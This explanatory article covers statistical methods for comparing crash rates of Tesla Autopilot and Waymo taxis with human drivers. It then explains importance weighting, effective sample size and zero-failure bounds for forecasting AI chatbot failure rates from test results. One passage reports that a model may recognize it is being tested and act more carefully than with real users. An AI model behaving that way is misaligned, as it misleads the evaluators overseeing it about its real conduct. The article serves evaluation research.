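Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes, both for cars using Autopilot and for cars using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Up to March 2021, cars using Autopilot had on average 43% fewer crashes per mile than cars using only active safety features. But people used Autopilot mainly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

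*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusted for this difference. Tesla did not publish mileage or crash rates by road type, so Goodall took both from other studies. The mileage came from an MIT study that recorded trips in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, made up 93% of the miles driven on Autopilot and 30% of the miles driven manually. The crash rates came from SHRP 2, a study that recorded 3,500 American drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. It found 386 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times as many.

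Goodall assumed that this ratio also held for Teslas, with or without Autopilot. If *f* is the crash rate on freeways, then

overall rate = (freeway share × *f*) + (other share × 2.01 × *f*).

In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's overall rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. Its freeway rate, *f*, was therefore 23.9 ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 22.3, and its rate on other roads was 44.9. Goodall then applied direct standardization, weighting both the Autopilot and non-Autopilot rates by the road mix of SHRP 2 drivers, who drove 28% of their miles on freeways. This raised Autopilot's rate to 38.6. The rate without Autopilot rose only from 48.8 to 49.5 because its road mix was already close to that of the SHRP 2 drivers.

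Adjustment reduces Autopilot's advantage in that quarter from 51% to 22%. The average advantage over all 11 quarters falls from 43% to 10%, and in two of those quarters Autopilot had the higher adjusted crash rate.

Goodall also adjusted for age, using a survey of 424 Tesla owners. Drivers under 25, who crash most often, made up 0.7% of the owners but 12% of licensed U.S. drivers. Reweighting to the ages of all licensed drivers raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. He had only one age distribution for all Teslas, so the adjustment raised both rates by the same proportion and didn't change how they compared.

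The 10% figure depends heavily on the borrowed ratio of 2.01. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) found that injury crashes were between 1.7 and 2.8 times as frequent per mile on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the city. In Goodall's calculation, a ratio of 1.7 would give Autopilot 19% fewer crashes, and 2.8 would give it 14% more.

The adjusted result also depends on how a crash is defined. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, which are much rarer than the crashes used in Goodall's ratio. SHRP 2 recorded airbag deployments about equally often on freeways and other roads, and adjusting with that ratio would leave Autopilot's advantage at about 47%. But SHRP 2 had only about nine such crashes. In the much larger police records that Scanlon and colleagues used, airbag crashes were more frequent on surface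 streets in every city, which supports adjusting for road type.

Tesla's data lacks the numbers of crashes and miles needed to calculate a margin of error, and its unclear threshold for counting a crash prevented Goodall from comparing Teslas with other cars. He also couldn't adjust for weather or congestion. Drivers often switch Autopilot off before they change lanes or leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, but the miles driven on Autopilot may still be easier than other miles on the same freeway.

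### Tesla's revised figures

In January 2023, Tesla revised its past reports, saying that it had found double-counted crashes, events without an airbag or restraint deployment, and invalid mileage records. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared the old and new figures and found that the revision lowered Autopilot's crash rate by up to 11% in some quarters and raised it by up to 13% in others.

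The revision affected the comparison group more. Tesla had previously reported miles driven without Autopilot in two categories, with and without active safety features, and it now combined them. The combined rate averaged 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, higher than both old rates (48.7 with the features and 69.7 without). It should have been close to the old rate with the features on, because automatic emergency braking switches on by default at the start of every drive. For the first quarter of 2021, the revision raised Autopilot's unadjusted advantage from 51% to 79%.

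Taken at face value, the figures for one quarter imply that Teslas drove about six times as far with the features off as with them on. Goodall could not determine the reason from the published data, which ran to the end of 2022. He considered whether Tesla counted the features as on only when all of them were running, but they can never all run at once, since one works only below 10 mph and another only above 40 mph.

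### Human benchmarks for driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis have no human driver, so researchers compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, calculate human crash rates from police records and official estimates of miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles in traffic, separate freeways from surface streets by road name and location, and calculate a separate rate for each urban area.

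They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two drivers. Dividing the number of crashes by the miles of all drivers would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are compared with a fleet that counts every crash involving one of its cars.

The first freeway-specific benchmarks for automated vehicles appeared in 2025. Human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles on Atlanta's freeways and 0.7 on Phoenix's. A driverless fleet in Phoenix with a rate of 2.4 would have more than three times the injury crash rate of local drivers, but it would match Atlanta's benchmark.

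In its public results, Waymo also weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its taxis drive there. This is indirect standardization, with human drivers as the reference. Waymo chooses where it operates, but the weighting is appropriate for testing whether its cars drive more safely than people on those streets.

By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers on surface streets.

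| Outcome | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact, even though it is uncertain. For example, Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are missing from police records. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

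Fatal crashes are too rare to compare separately. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that even a fleet with 75% fewer fatal crashes on freeways would have to drive between 0.7 and 1.9 billion miles, depending on the city, to demonstrate the reduction.

### What counts as a crash

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, driverless operators had to report almost any contact, including scrapes that human drivers would not usually report to the police.

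*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) tries to apply the same reporting threshold to crashes of automated vehicles and of human drivers. It is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years, leaving out freeways.

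The number of crashes counted depends heavily on the threshold for including a crash. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the study period, and human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the study sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
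| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row and give a 95% interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction. This interval doesn't include the uncertainty in their judgments, although they rated 39 of the 64 crashes only "maybe" reportable. As a check, they searched the federal records for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had rated reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. At those rates, the police would have been involved in about 82 of Waymo's 372 crashes. Using 82 instead of 64 would still put Waymo's crash rate 60% below that of human drivers.

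The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 76%, while Waymo reports 90%. The human benchmarks there differ even more, at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the institute's study and 6.71 in Waymo's. Waymo's benchmark is about 1.4 to 1.5 times the institute's in Phoenix and Los Angeles, as the correction for unreported crashes would produce, but more than five times the institute's in San Francisco.

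Much of that gap probably comes from how the two estimates account for location. The institute averaged over the whole urbanized area, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its taxis use most. The institute understates Waymo's advantage there if those streets are as risky as Waymo's model implies, but Waymo overstates it if the model overestimates their risk.

The institute's check is only partly independent, because it relies on Waymo's own mileage. Waymo also quotes the institute's chief research officer on its website under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". But Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily supplies its mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of driverless vehicles run by Cruise, a former competitor, that people might have reported to the police, but could not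 calculate a comparable rate from them.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, describes a study by Di Lillo and colleagues, a team that includes Waymo researchers. The team compared other people's liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. They matched the human benchmark to Waymo's service areas by zip code.

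Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than expected. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving the newest generation of cars. Because there were only two injury claims, the 92% reduction has an interval of roughly 71% to 99% from chance alone.

A zip code shows where a human driver keeps the car, but much of the driving may happen elsewhere. The human benchmark also covers all roads. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them lowers the benchmark and probably understates Waymo's advantage on surface streets. Claims also depend on blame, so they come closer than police-reported crashes to measuring the crashes a driver causes. For example, a driver who hits a stationary taxi from behind will seldom have a good claim against its operator.

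### Crash types without mileage

Where operators publish no mileage, researchers can still compare the types of crashes their vehicles have. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort operators' crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The ranges cover several definitions of a reportable crash.

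These results don't measure how often the cars crash, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same share of each type.

In rear-end collisions, automated cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time another vehicle struck them, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23. For human drivers as a group the ratio is 1, because each collision has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. The low ratio could mean that automated cars rarely hit others, or that they brake abruptly and others hit them more often. Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage to compare rates per mile, and found that its cars hit others from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, although the interval for that figure just includes no difference. Abrupt braking therefore does not seem to explain the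 low ratio, at least for Waymo.

Jang also shows how fleet practices distort measures of severity. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after minor damage. Serious reversing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers if any tow makes a crash serious, but none remain if only a tow of the other vehicle does.

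Empty cars similarly complicate injury figures. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers, but about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside. When the driverless car was occupied, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. Having no passengers does prevent some injuries, but it isn't evidence that the car drives better.

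### The RAVE checklist and what chatbots lack

A group of academics, developers and insurers wrote the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) to prevent many of these errors. Its lead author works for Waymo. According to Scanlon and colleagues' summary of the checklist, researchers should match the exposure of the two groups, use the same units, align the definitions and reporting of crashes, analyse the data in several ways and let others reproduce the results. Waymo says the checklist is becoming an international standard.

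A similar study of chatbots would lack an agreed unit of exposure like the mile, since companies can count messages, conversations or users. Outsiders also have no equivalent of the federal crash reports, because no US regulator collects a report on every harmful chatbot conversation. A harmful conversation may be visible only to the user and the company, whereas a collision usually involves another road user who can call the police or claim compensation.

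Chatbots have no outside benchmark comparable to the crash rates of human drivers. Someone who didn't ask a chatbot for advice might ask a friend, search the web or do nothing, and nobody records how often each of these leads to harm. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that incident data cannot support comparisons between deployed AI systems unless the outcomes, exposure, conditions of use and comparison group match. Researchers could compare two chatbots without a human benchmark, but both companies would still have to disclose how much people use their products and for what.

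## Importance weighting from test prompts to real traffic

Test designers favour hard cases, so an evaluator who wants to forecast how often an AI system will fail in use has to correct for that selection. Importance weighting does this by counting each test result more or less heavily, depending on how common that kind of case is in the target population.

### The weighted failure rate

Let x be a case, such as a prompt or a type of prompt. If p_test(x) is its probability in the test and p_target(x) is its probability in the target population, its importance weight is

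w(x) = p_target(x) / p_test(x).

A case that is three times as common in traffic as in the test has a weight of 3. Let y be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. With n tests, the plain weighted failure rate is

plain estimate = (sum of w(x) × y) / n.

The test draws each case with probability p_test(x), and multiplying by the weight turns this into p_target(x). So on average, each kind of case contributes as much to the estimate as it would in real traffic.

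The self-normalized version divides by the total weight instead of the number of tests:

self-normalized estimate = (sum of w(x) × y) / (sum of w(x)).

If a system failed every test, the plain estimate would equal the average weight, which could be 1.1 by chance, giving a failure rate of 110%. The self-normalized estimate would be exactly 100%. It has a small bias that shrinks as the test grows, but it still works if all the weights are wrong by the same factor.

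When x is a stratum, importance weighting is the same as direct standardization. For example, the developer of the invented product with a crude rate of 1.01% might run 10,000 tests, mostly on personal advice.

| Use | Share of traffic | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60% | 20% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Work and study | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 10 | 15 |
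| Personal advice | 10% | 60% | 1/6 | 480 | 80 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 492 | 101 |

The unweighted failure rate is 4.92%, while the weighted rate is 1.01%, which matches the rate in traffic. If a stratum has m of the n tests and k failures, each of its tests has a weight equal to the stratum's share of traffic divided by m/n. The stratum then contributes its share of traffic times k/m to the plain weighted estimate. Direct standardization gives the same result when traffic is the shared mix.

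*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends this correction for benchmarks that report a score for each subject, with the shares taken from usage logs. In the paper's model, a system's knowledge has gaps of different sizes. Users encounter the larger gaps more often, and errors there are also larger. Under the baseline distribution of gaps, a benchmark that weights every gap equally reports half the average error (measured as a variance) that users experience.

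### Estimating weights for free text

Most free-text prompts occur only once, so nobody can count how common each one is. The usual solution is to mix test prompts with a sample of real ones and train a classifier to tell them apart. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that prompt x came from traffic, then

w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (number of test prompts / number of traffic prompts).

The first factor is the odds that a prompt like x came from traffic. These odds depend partly on how many test prompts and real prompts the evaluator put into the mixture, and the second factor corrects for this. With 1,000 test prompts and 10,000 real ones, a prompt with c(x) = 0.9 has odds of 9 and a weight of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. It is slightly rarer in traffic than in the test, even though the classifier gives it a 90% probability of having come from traffic.

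The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, which is harder to achieve than predicting the right source. Raising c(x) from 0.99 to 0.999 leaves the predicted source unchanged but multiplies the weight by about ten. The evaluator should also train the classifier on prompts other than those being weighted, because it could otherwise memorize where each prompt came from.

If the classifier separates the two sources almost perfectly, a handful of test prompts receive nearly all the weight. Suppose the evaluator mixes 1,000 test prompts with 1,000 real ones, and the classifier assigns 990 of the test prompts a 0.001 probability of being real traffic and the other ten a probability of 0.9. Those ten have a weight of 9 each and carry 99% of the total. If the system fails on one of them, the self-normalized estimate is at least 9.9%. If it fails on none of them, the estimate is close to zero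 regardless of the results on the other 990. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would be as informative, is only about ten. The weights also average 0.09 instead of about 1, which is a useful warning sign. If the classifier gave every test prompt a probability of zero, all the weights would be zero and there would be no estimate.

Some of this separation may be harmless. A classifier could recognize test prompts because they share a template or always end with a full stop, which probably has no effect on whether the system fails. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the classifier only features that plausibly matter, such as topic, language and signs of distress. The weights are then steadier, but they no longer correct for any important feature she left out.

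Safety benchmarks differ considerably from ordinary use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from the chat collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries, and a second measure gave almost the same result. Part of the gap is expected because real queries are so varied that any narrow set of prompts would differ from most of them. Kaur also notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary users, so the benchmarks may be much closer to what real attackers write.

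AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. But as Kaur points out, this result alone puts no limit on the failure rate in traffic, because all the failures could come from requests that the benchmark hardly includes.

### The covariate-shift assumption

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of prompts differs between test and use but the model fails equally often on the same prompt in both. If the failure rate for a given prompt also changes, the weighted estimate will be wrong even with perfect weights and unlimited test data.

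One reason for a change is that the prompt is only part of what the model receives. "Should I just do it?" is a harmless question after discussing haircuts but not after an hour discussing suicide. A model with access to a user's files can delete them, but in a test without tools it can only describe how to. A company that builds a product on the model may add a system prompt telling it to play a flirtatious character.

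The evaluator can account for history, tools and system prompts by including them in x. She then needs test cases with long conversations and working tools, and must estimate how common each combination is in traffic. A fuller description of each case makes the assumption more plausible, but it also gives the classifier more ways to tell tests from traffic, which makes the weights more uneven.

Differences in grading are harder to fix. If experts grade the test and an automatic classifier monitors traffic, the same response can count as a failure in one and not in the other. The unit of counting can also differ. Kaur describes a test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 in which the model answered each of 328 prompts five times, and four prompts produced a response judged harmful. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users receive single responses. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640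 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

The people who grade replies may also differ from the people who use the product. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the rater's characteristics in x, along with the prompt and the reply. It also corrects for raters who skip disturbing material by dividing each weight by the probability that a rater completes the rating. If only one in four raters finishes a certain kind of item, each completed rating counts four times as much. The correction assumes that raters who skip an item would have given it the same ratings as similar raters who finish it.

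A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Weighting can't correct for this, because the model would respond differently to the same prompt in real use. Rewriting the prompts may help a little. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a simple classifier rated 14.8% of the original test prompts as more like real use than a test, and 26.4% after a language model had rewritten them.

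The evaluator can't detect any of these violations from test results alone. She would have to grade a random sample of real traffic by the same standard and compare the results with her forecast.

### Oversampling with known probabilities

An evaluator who can sample real traffic doesn't need a classifier to estimate the weights. She sets each conversation's probability of being sampled and weights the conversation by the reciprocal of that probability. This lets her oversample risky conversations without biasing her estimate of the overall rate.

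Suppose an automatic screen flags 10,000 of a million conversations as risky. Reviewers read 2,000 of the flagged conversations and 2,000 of the other 990,000, so each flagged conversation they read represents 5 conversations and each unflagged one represents 495. They find 200 failures among the flagged conversations they read and 1 among the unflagged ones. The estimated total is 200 × 5 + 1 × 495 = 1,495 failures, or about 0.15% of all conversations.

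Without weights, the failure rate in the pooled sample is 201 out of 4,000, or 5.0%. If the reviewers had read 1,000 flagged conversations and 3,000 others, the pooled rate would have been about 2.5%, although the traffic was the same. A pooled rate from an arbitrary mixture depends on the sample sizes the evaluator chose, so it doesn't estimate the failure rate of anything outside the sample.

The weighted estimate is unbiased but uncertain. A single unflagged failure accounted for a third of it, and finding a second would have raised the total to 1,990. Reading more flagged conversations would barely reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the failures the screen misses.

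Researchers use the same weights when they test safety detectors. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) samples a fraction p of the unsafe examples and half of the ordinary safe ones, then weights them by 1/p and 2, respectively. These weights restore the original collection's proportions, which may not match any product's traffic.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, show how a test sample can mislead when no one records how it was selected. They studied expressions of grievance in Facebook posts, which analysts look for when assessing threats of violence. A widely used dictionary scores sentences on 22 themes, such as threats and desperation, by the words they contain. In an existing set of 2,000 sentences in five languages, half supposedly scored high on the dictionary and half were supposedly random, but every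 "random" sentence scored below 0.05, and 985 of the 1,000 scored exactly zero.

Annotators found at least one of the themes in 45.7% of the high-scoring half and 22.8% of the low-scoring half. The rate for the whole set is 34% because the set took equal numbers from each half. Tian and Rizoiu write that a pooled score from an arbitrary mixture "estimates no well-defined quantity" unless the analyst knows the inclusion probabilities. They built a new benchmark that included 1,500 sentences drawn at random before anyone ran the dictionary, and 12.9% of these contained at least one of the themes.

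The dictionary's apparent accuracy also depended on the sample. On the new benchmark, its AUROC was 0.781 among high-scoring sentences and 0.512 among low-scoring ones (0.5 is no better than guessing). In the random sample, it was 0.628.

Reweighting the two halves of the old set could not have produced 12.9%, because any weighted average of 45.7% and 22.8% is at least 22.8%. The old set had no sentences with middling scores, but including them could explain the lower figure only if they contained grievance less often than sentences with almost no dictionary words, which seems unlikely. More plausibly, the labelling standard changed. The old set's annotators saw each sentence without the rest of its post, and its figures include sentences with even slight or ambiguous evidence of grievance. Knowing the inclusion probabilities would have made it possible to correct for the sampling, but not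 for this difference in labelling.

### Adding cheap automatic grades

Reliable labels are expensive, whereas a language model can grade every prompt cheaply but makes mistakes. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine the two in a method called LACE. An evaluator collects automatic grades for all the prompts and reliable labels for a random subset. To estimate a rate in deployment, she calculates three self-normalized averages with the importance weights and combines them:

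estimate = labelled rate − b × (automatic rate on the labelled prompts − automatic rate on all prompts).

Suppose the weighted failure rate is 6% on the labelled prompts. The automatic grader reports a 10% failure rate on those prompts but only 8% on the whole set, so the labelled subset probably contains too many difficult prompts. With b = 0.5, the estimate falls to 6% − 0.5 × 2% = 5%. The grader can be much too strict without biasing the result, because the estimate uses only the difference between its two averages.

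The evaluator chooses b to make the estimate as precise as possible, based on how closely the automatic grades follow the reliable labels. The calculation uses the squares of the importance weights, so a few heavily weighted prompts can dominate it. With several automatic signals, each has its own coefficient. In theory, the best choice of b divides the variance by

1 / [1 − (1 − labelled fraction) × R²],

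where R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the automatic signals explain. If the evaluator labels 2% of the prompts and R² is 0.5, the variance roughly halves, which is worth about as much as doubling the number of labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well LACE estimates the way accuracy varies with features such as difficulty or question length. They used three language models and eight benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. They revealed the correct answers for 50, 100 or 200 questions and used six automatic signals, including a stronger model's grades and each model's confidence in its own answers. On average, LACE's mean squared error was 5.5 times smaller than with the revealed answers alone, while the next best method's was 2.6 times smaller. LACE did best in all 72 combinations of model, benchmark and number of labels.

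These results don't show how well the method would work for a deployed product. The researchers derived the deployment-weighted estimate mathematically but did not test it, and their proof assumes covariate shift and known importance weights. The experiments also measured error relative to the same 500 questions, not a wider population. With 200 of the 500 questions labelled, the maximum theoretical gain for a wider population is 2.5 times, less than half the 5.4 times measured. This limit is much higher with a large pool of unlabelled prompts.

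Rare failures would also be a problem. If a system fails once in 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 200 will usually contain no failures. The labels then don't vary, so b is zero and the estimate is zero regardless of the automatic grader's output. An evaluator would have to oversample risky prompts for labelling and correct for the oversampling as well.

Guerdan and colleagues' method estimates importance weights from numerical summaries of the text, then trains a second model to predict human ratings. That model's inputs include ratings from a language model told to answer as a particular kind of person. The final estimate is the average predicted rating in the target population plus a correction, which is the weighted average of actual minus predicted ratings in the labelled sample.

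The approach is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be good. If the predictions are right, the differences average out to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the correction equals the average error of the predictions in the target population, so adding it removes that error. In experiments with simulated sampling bias, the method's confidence intervals remained reliable under more bias than those of competing methods. The method still requires similar people to give the same ratings to the same replies in both settings. If both models are poor, the estimate can be badly wrong.

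### Restoring the mix of difficulty

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* used weights to restore the original mix of difficulty among its rewritten prompts. A language model rewrote them in the styles of 1,200 imaginary people, but it refused 21% of the commonsense questions and 10% of the programming tasks, and a further check removed rewrites that had lost necessary information. With ten difficulty groups, the correction was

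adjusted score = sum over groups of (share of original questions × average score on surviving rewrites).

This is poststratification, which averages the results across strata, weighting each stratum by its share of the target population. Suppose half of the original questions are hard, but only 40% of the surviving questions are. If a model answers 90% of the easy questions correctly and 50% of the hard ones, its unadjusted score is 74% and its adjusted score is 70%.

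The adjustment uses the original benchmark as its target population, so it doesn't make the questions any more like real traffic. It also assumes that surviving rewrites are as hard as the missing ones in the same group. This may not hold, because adding rewrites on which two checking models disagreed lowered the scores about 88% of the time. But some of those rewrites may have lost the information needed to answer the question, which would also lower the scores.

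The mix of writing styles could matter as well as the mix of difficulty. Qwen-3-32B solved 18% of the programming tasks in the styles that models handled best and 12% in those they handled worst. But the study weighted each imaginary person by how many of their rewrites survived, and nobody knows how common these styles are among real users. In a simulation based on a public leaderboard, changing the mix of styles moved a model by up to 19 places. The rankings would probably move less in practice, because the simulation held all the other models' scores fixed, whereas the same styles tended to lower every model's score.

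## Unstable weights and missing cases

A weighted failure rate can depend almost entirely on a handful of tests if those tests represent a large share of real traffic. It can also leave out part of the traffic, because weighting cannot account for a kind of conversation the evaluator never tested.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size summarizes how uneven the weights are:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

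It equals the number of tests if all the weights are the same, and falls towards 1 as a single test takes over.

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 tests, 50 of which involve a user in a crisis. Crises make up 0.5% of her tests but 5% of traffic, so each of the 50 has a weight of 10, and each of the other 9,950 has a weight of about 0.95. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 14,070, so the effective sample size is about 7,100. Even with an effective sample that large, a single failure among the 50 crisis tests raises the estimated failure rate by 10/10,000, or 100 per 100,000.

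Suppose the system's true failure rate is 1,000 per 100,000 in crises and 10 per 100,000 in other conversations. The overall rate is then 59.5 per 100,000, of which crises account for 50. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 71, which is larger than the rate itself. A random sample of only 1,200 real conversations would be as precise. In about 60% of weighted test runs, none of the 50 crisis tests would fail, so the estimate would miss crisis failures, which make up 84% of all failures.

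Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, explain why the formula can be so far off. The effective sample size is meant to be the number of cases drawn directly from the target population that would give an equally precise estimate. That number depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same weighted tests might be good for estimating the average length of a reply and nearly useless for estimating a failure rate. The usual formula approximates this number from the weights alone. In one of their examples, a sample drawn directly from the target population is used to estimate the probability of a rare event. All the weights are equal, so the formula gives the actual sample size. As the event gets rarer, the relative error of the estimate grows without limit, but the formula's result stays the same.

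Elvira and colleagues suggest a version that multiplies each weight by the outcome, so that only failures count. If the evaluator finds one failure in a crisis and ten elsewhere, those 11 failures are equivalent to about 3.5 equally weighted ones. This version gives a much better warning, but it needs at least one failure, because with none the formula is zero divided by zero.

### How many tests a weighted estimate needs

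Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under conditions common in large systems, the required number of tests is roughly exp(*D*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over cases in the target population. Because this number grows exponentially with *D*, a moderate increase in the mismatch between test and traffic can make the required sample enormous.

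For the crisis example, exp(*D*) is only 1.07, because most of the weights are close to 1. But this result only concerns absolute error, which is tiny even for an estimate of zero when failures are rare. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis give a second result that compares the test sample with only the failing conversations in traffic. By that standard, the example needs about 11,600 tests to reach the threshold, and many more to be comfortably past it.

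*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces this approximate threshold with an exact condition. The ratio of the estimate to the true rate approaches 1 only if a typical failure from the target population would contribute a negligible amount compared with the true rate. A crisis failure contributes 100 per 100,000, more than the true rate of 59.5, so the example is far from meeting the condition.

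The evaluator can't rely on a standard error calculated from the same tests either. If none of the 50 crisis tests fails, the estimated variance for crises is zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this problem with sequences of 100 coin flips, using a fair coin to estimate a quantity, known to equal 1, for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small with up to a million samples, which gave a false impression of accuracy.

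Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest 1% as a possible threshold. The crisis tests would pass, with an average share of 0.1%. The two also give a counterexample to their own check, in which a single case makes up about half of the target population but the test very rarely draws it. A sample that misses this case has equal weights, so it passes.

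### The rule of three

An evaluator who sees no failures can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

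*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 and credits it to Hanley. For 50 crisis tests with no failures, the rule gives an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 5.8%. Since crises are 5% of traffic, they could produce up to about 300 failures per 100,000 conversations, even though their estimated failure rate is zero.

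It would be a mistake to put the effective sample size into the rule. With no failures in any of the 10,000 tests, 3/7,100 gives an upper bound of 42 per 100,000, a seventh of what the crisis tests allow. The correct bound follows from the same reasoning. Observing no failures is plausible at the 5% level as long as the expected number of failures in the whole test is at most 3. The overall rate is highest if all 3 belong to the stratum with the largest weight, so

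upper bound ≈ 3 × largest weight / number of tests.

This gives 3 × 10/10,000, or 300 per 100,000. The other 9,950 tests don't lower it at all.

Drug companies use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups such as age bands, but that it may paradoxically overstate how common a side effect is when nobody in the trial had it.

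This matters when somebody uses the bound in another calculation. If a company hired enough staff to handle 300 failures per 100,000 conversations for every stratum with few tests, it would hire far too many people. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for being "candid" instead of "conservative", by combining the test results with whatever else is known. If the evaluator thinks her earlier knowledge is worth 100 crisis tests with one failure, her estimate of the failure rate in crisis conversations becomes 0.7%, with an upper limit of about 2%. The drawback is that this knowledge may come from a different model.

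### Cases that nobody tested

Importance weighting requires support, meaning that every kind of case in the target population also occurs in the test. If a stratum has no test cases, there is no result to weight, and the weight itself is undefined because it equals the stratum's share of traffic divided by its share of the test, which is zero.

The two kinds of weighted estimate hide missing cases in different ways. Suppose 2% of conversations are in languages that the test leaves out. The plain estimate adds nothing for them, as if the system never failed in those languages. The self-normalized estimate divides by the total weight of the tested cases, as if the system failed at the same rate in the untested languages as in everything else. If the evaluator knows the traffic shares, she can detect the gap because the average weight is 0.98 instead of 1. If the weights come from a classifier,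 she should look through the sample of real prompts for any unlike those in the test, since she can't tell what is missing from the test prompts alone.

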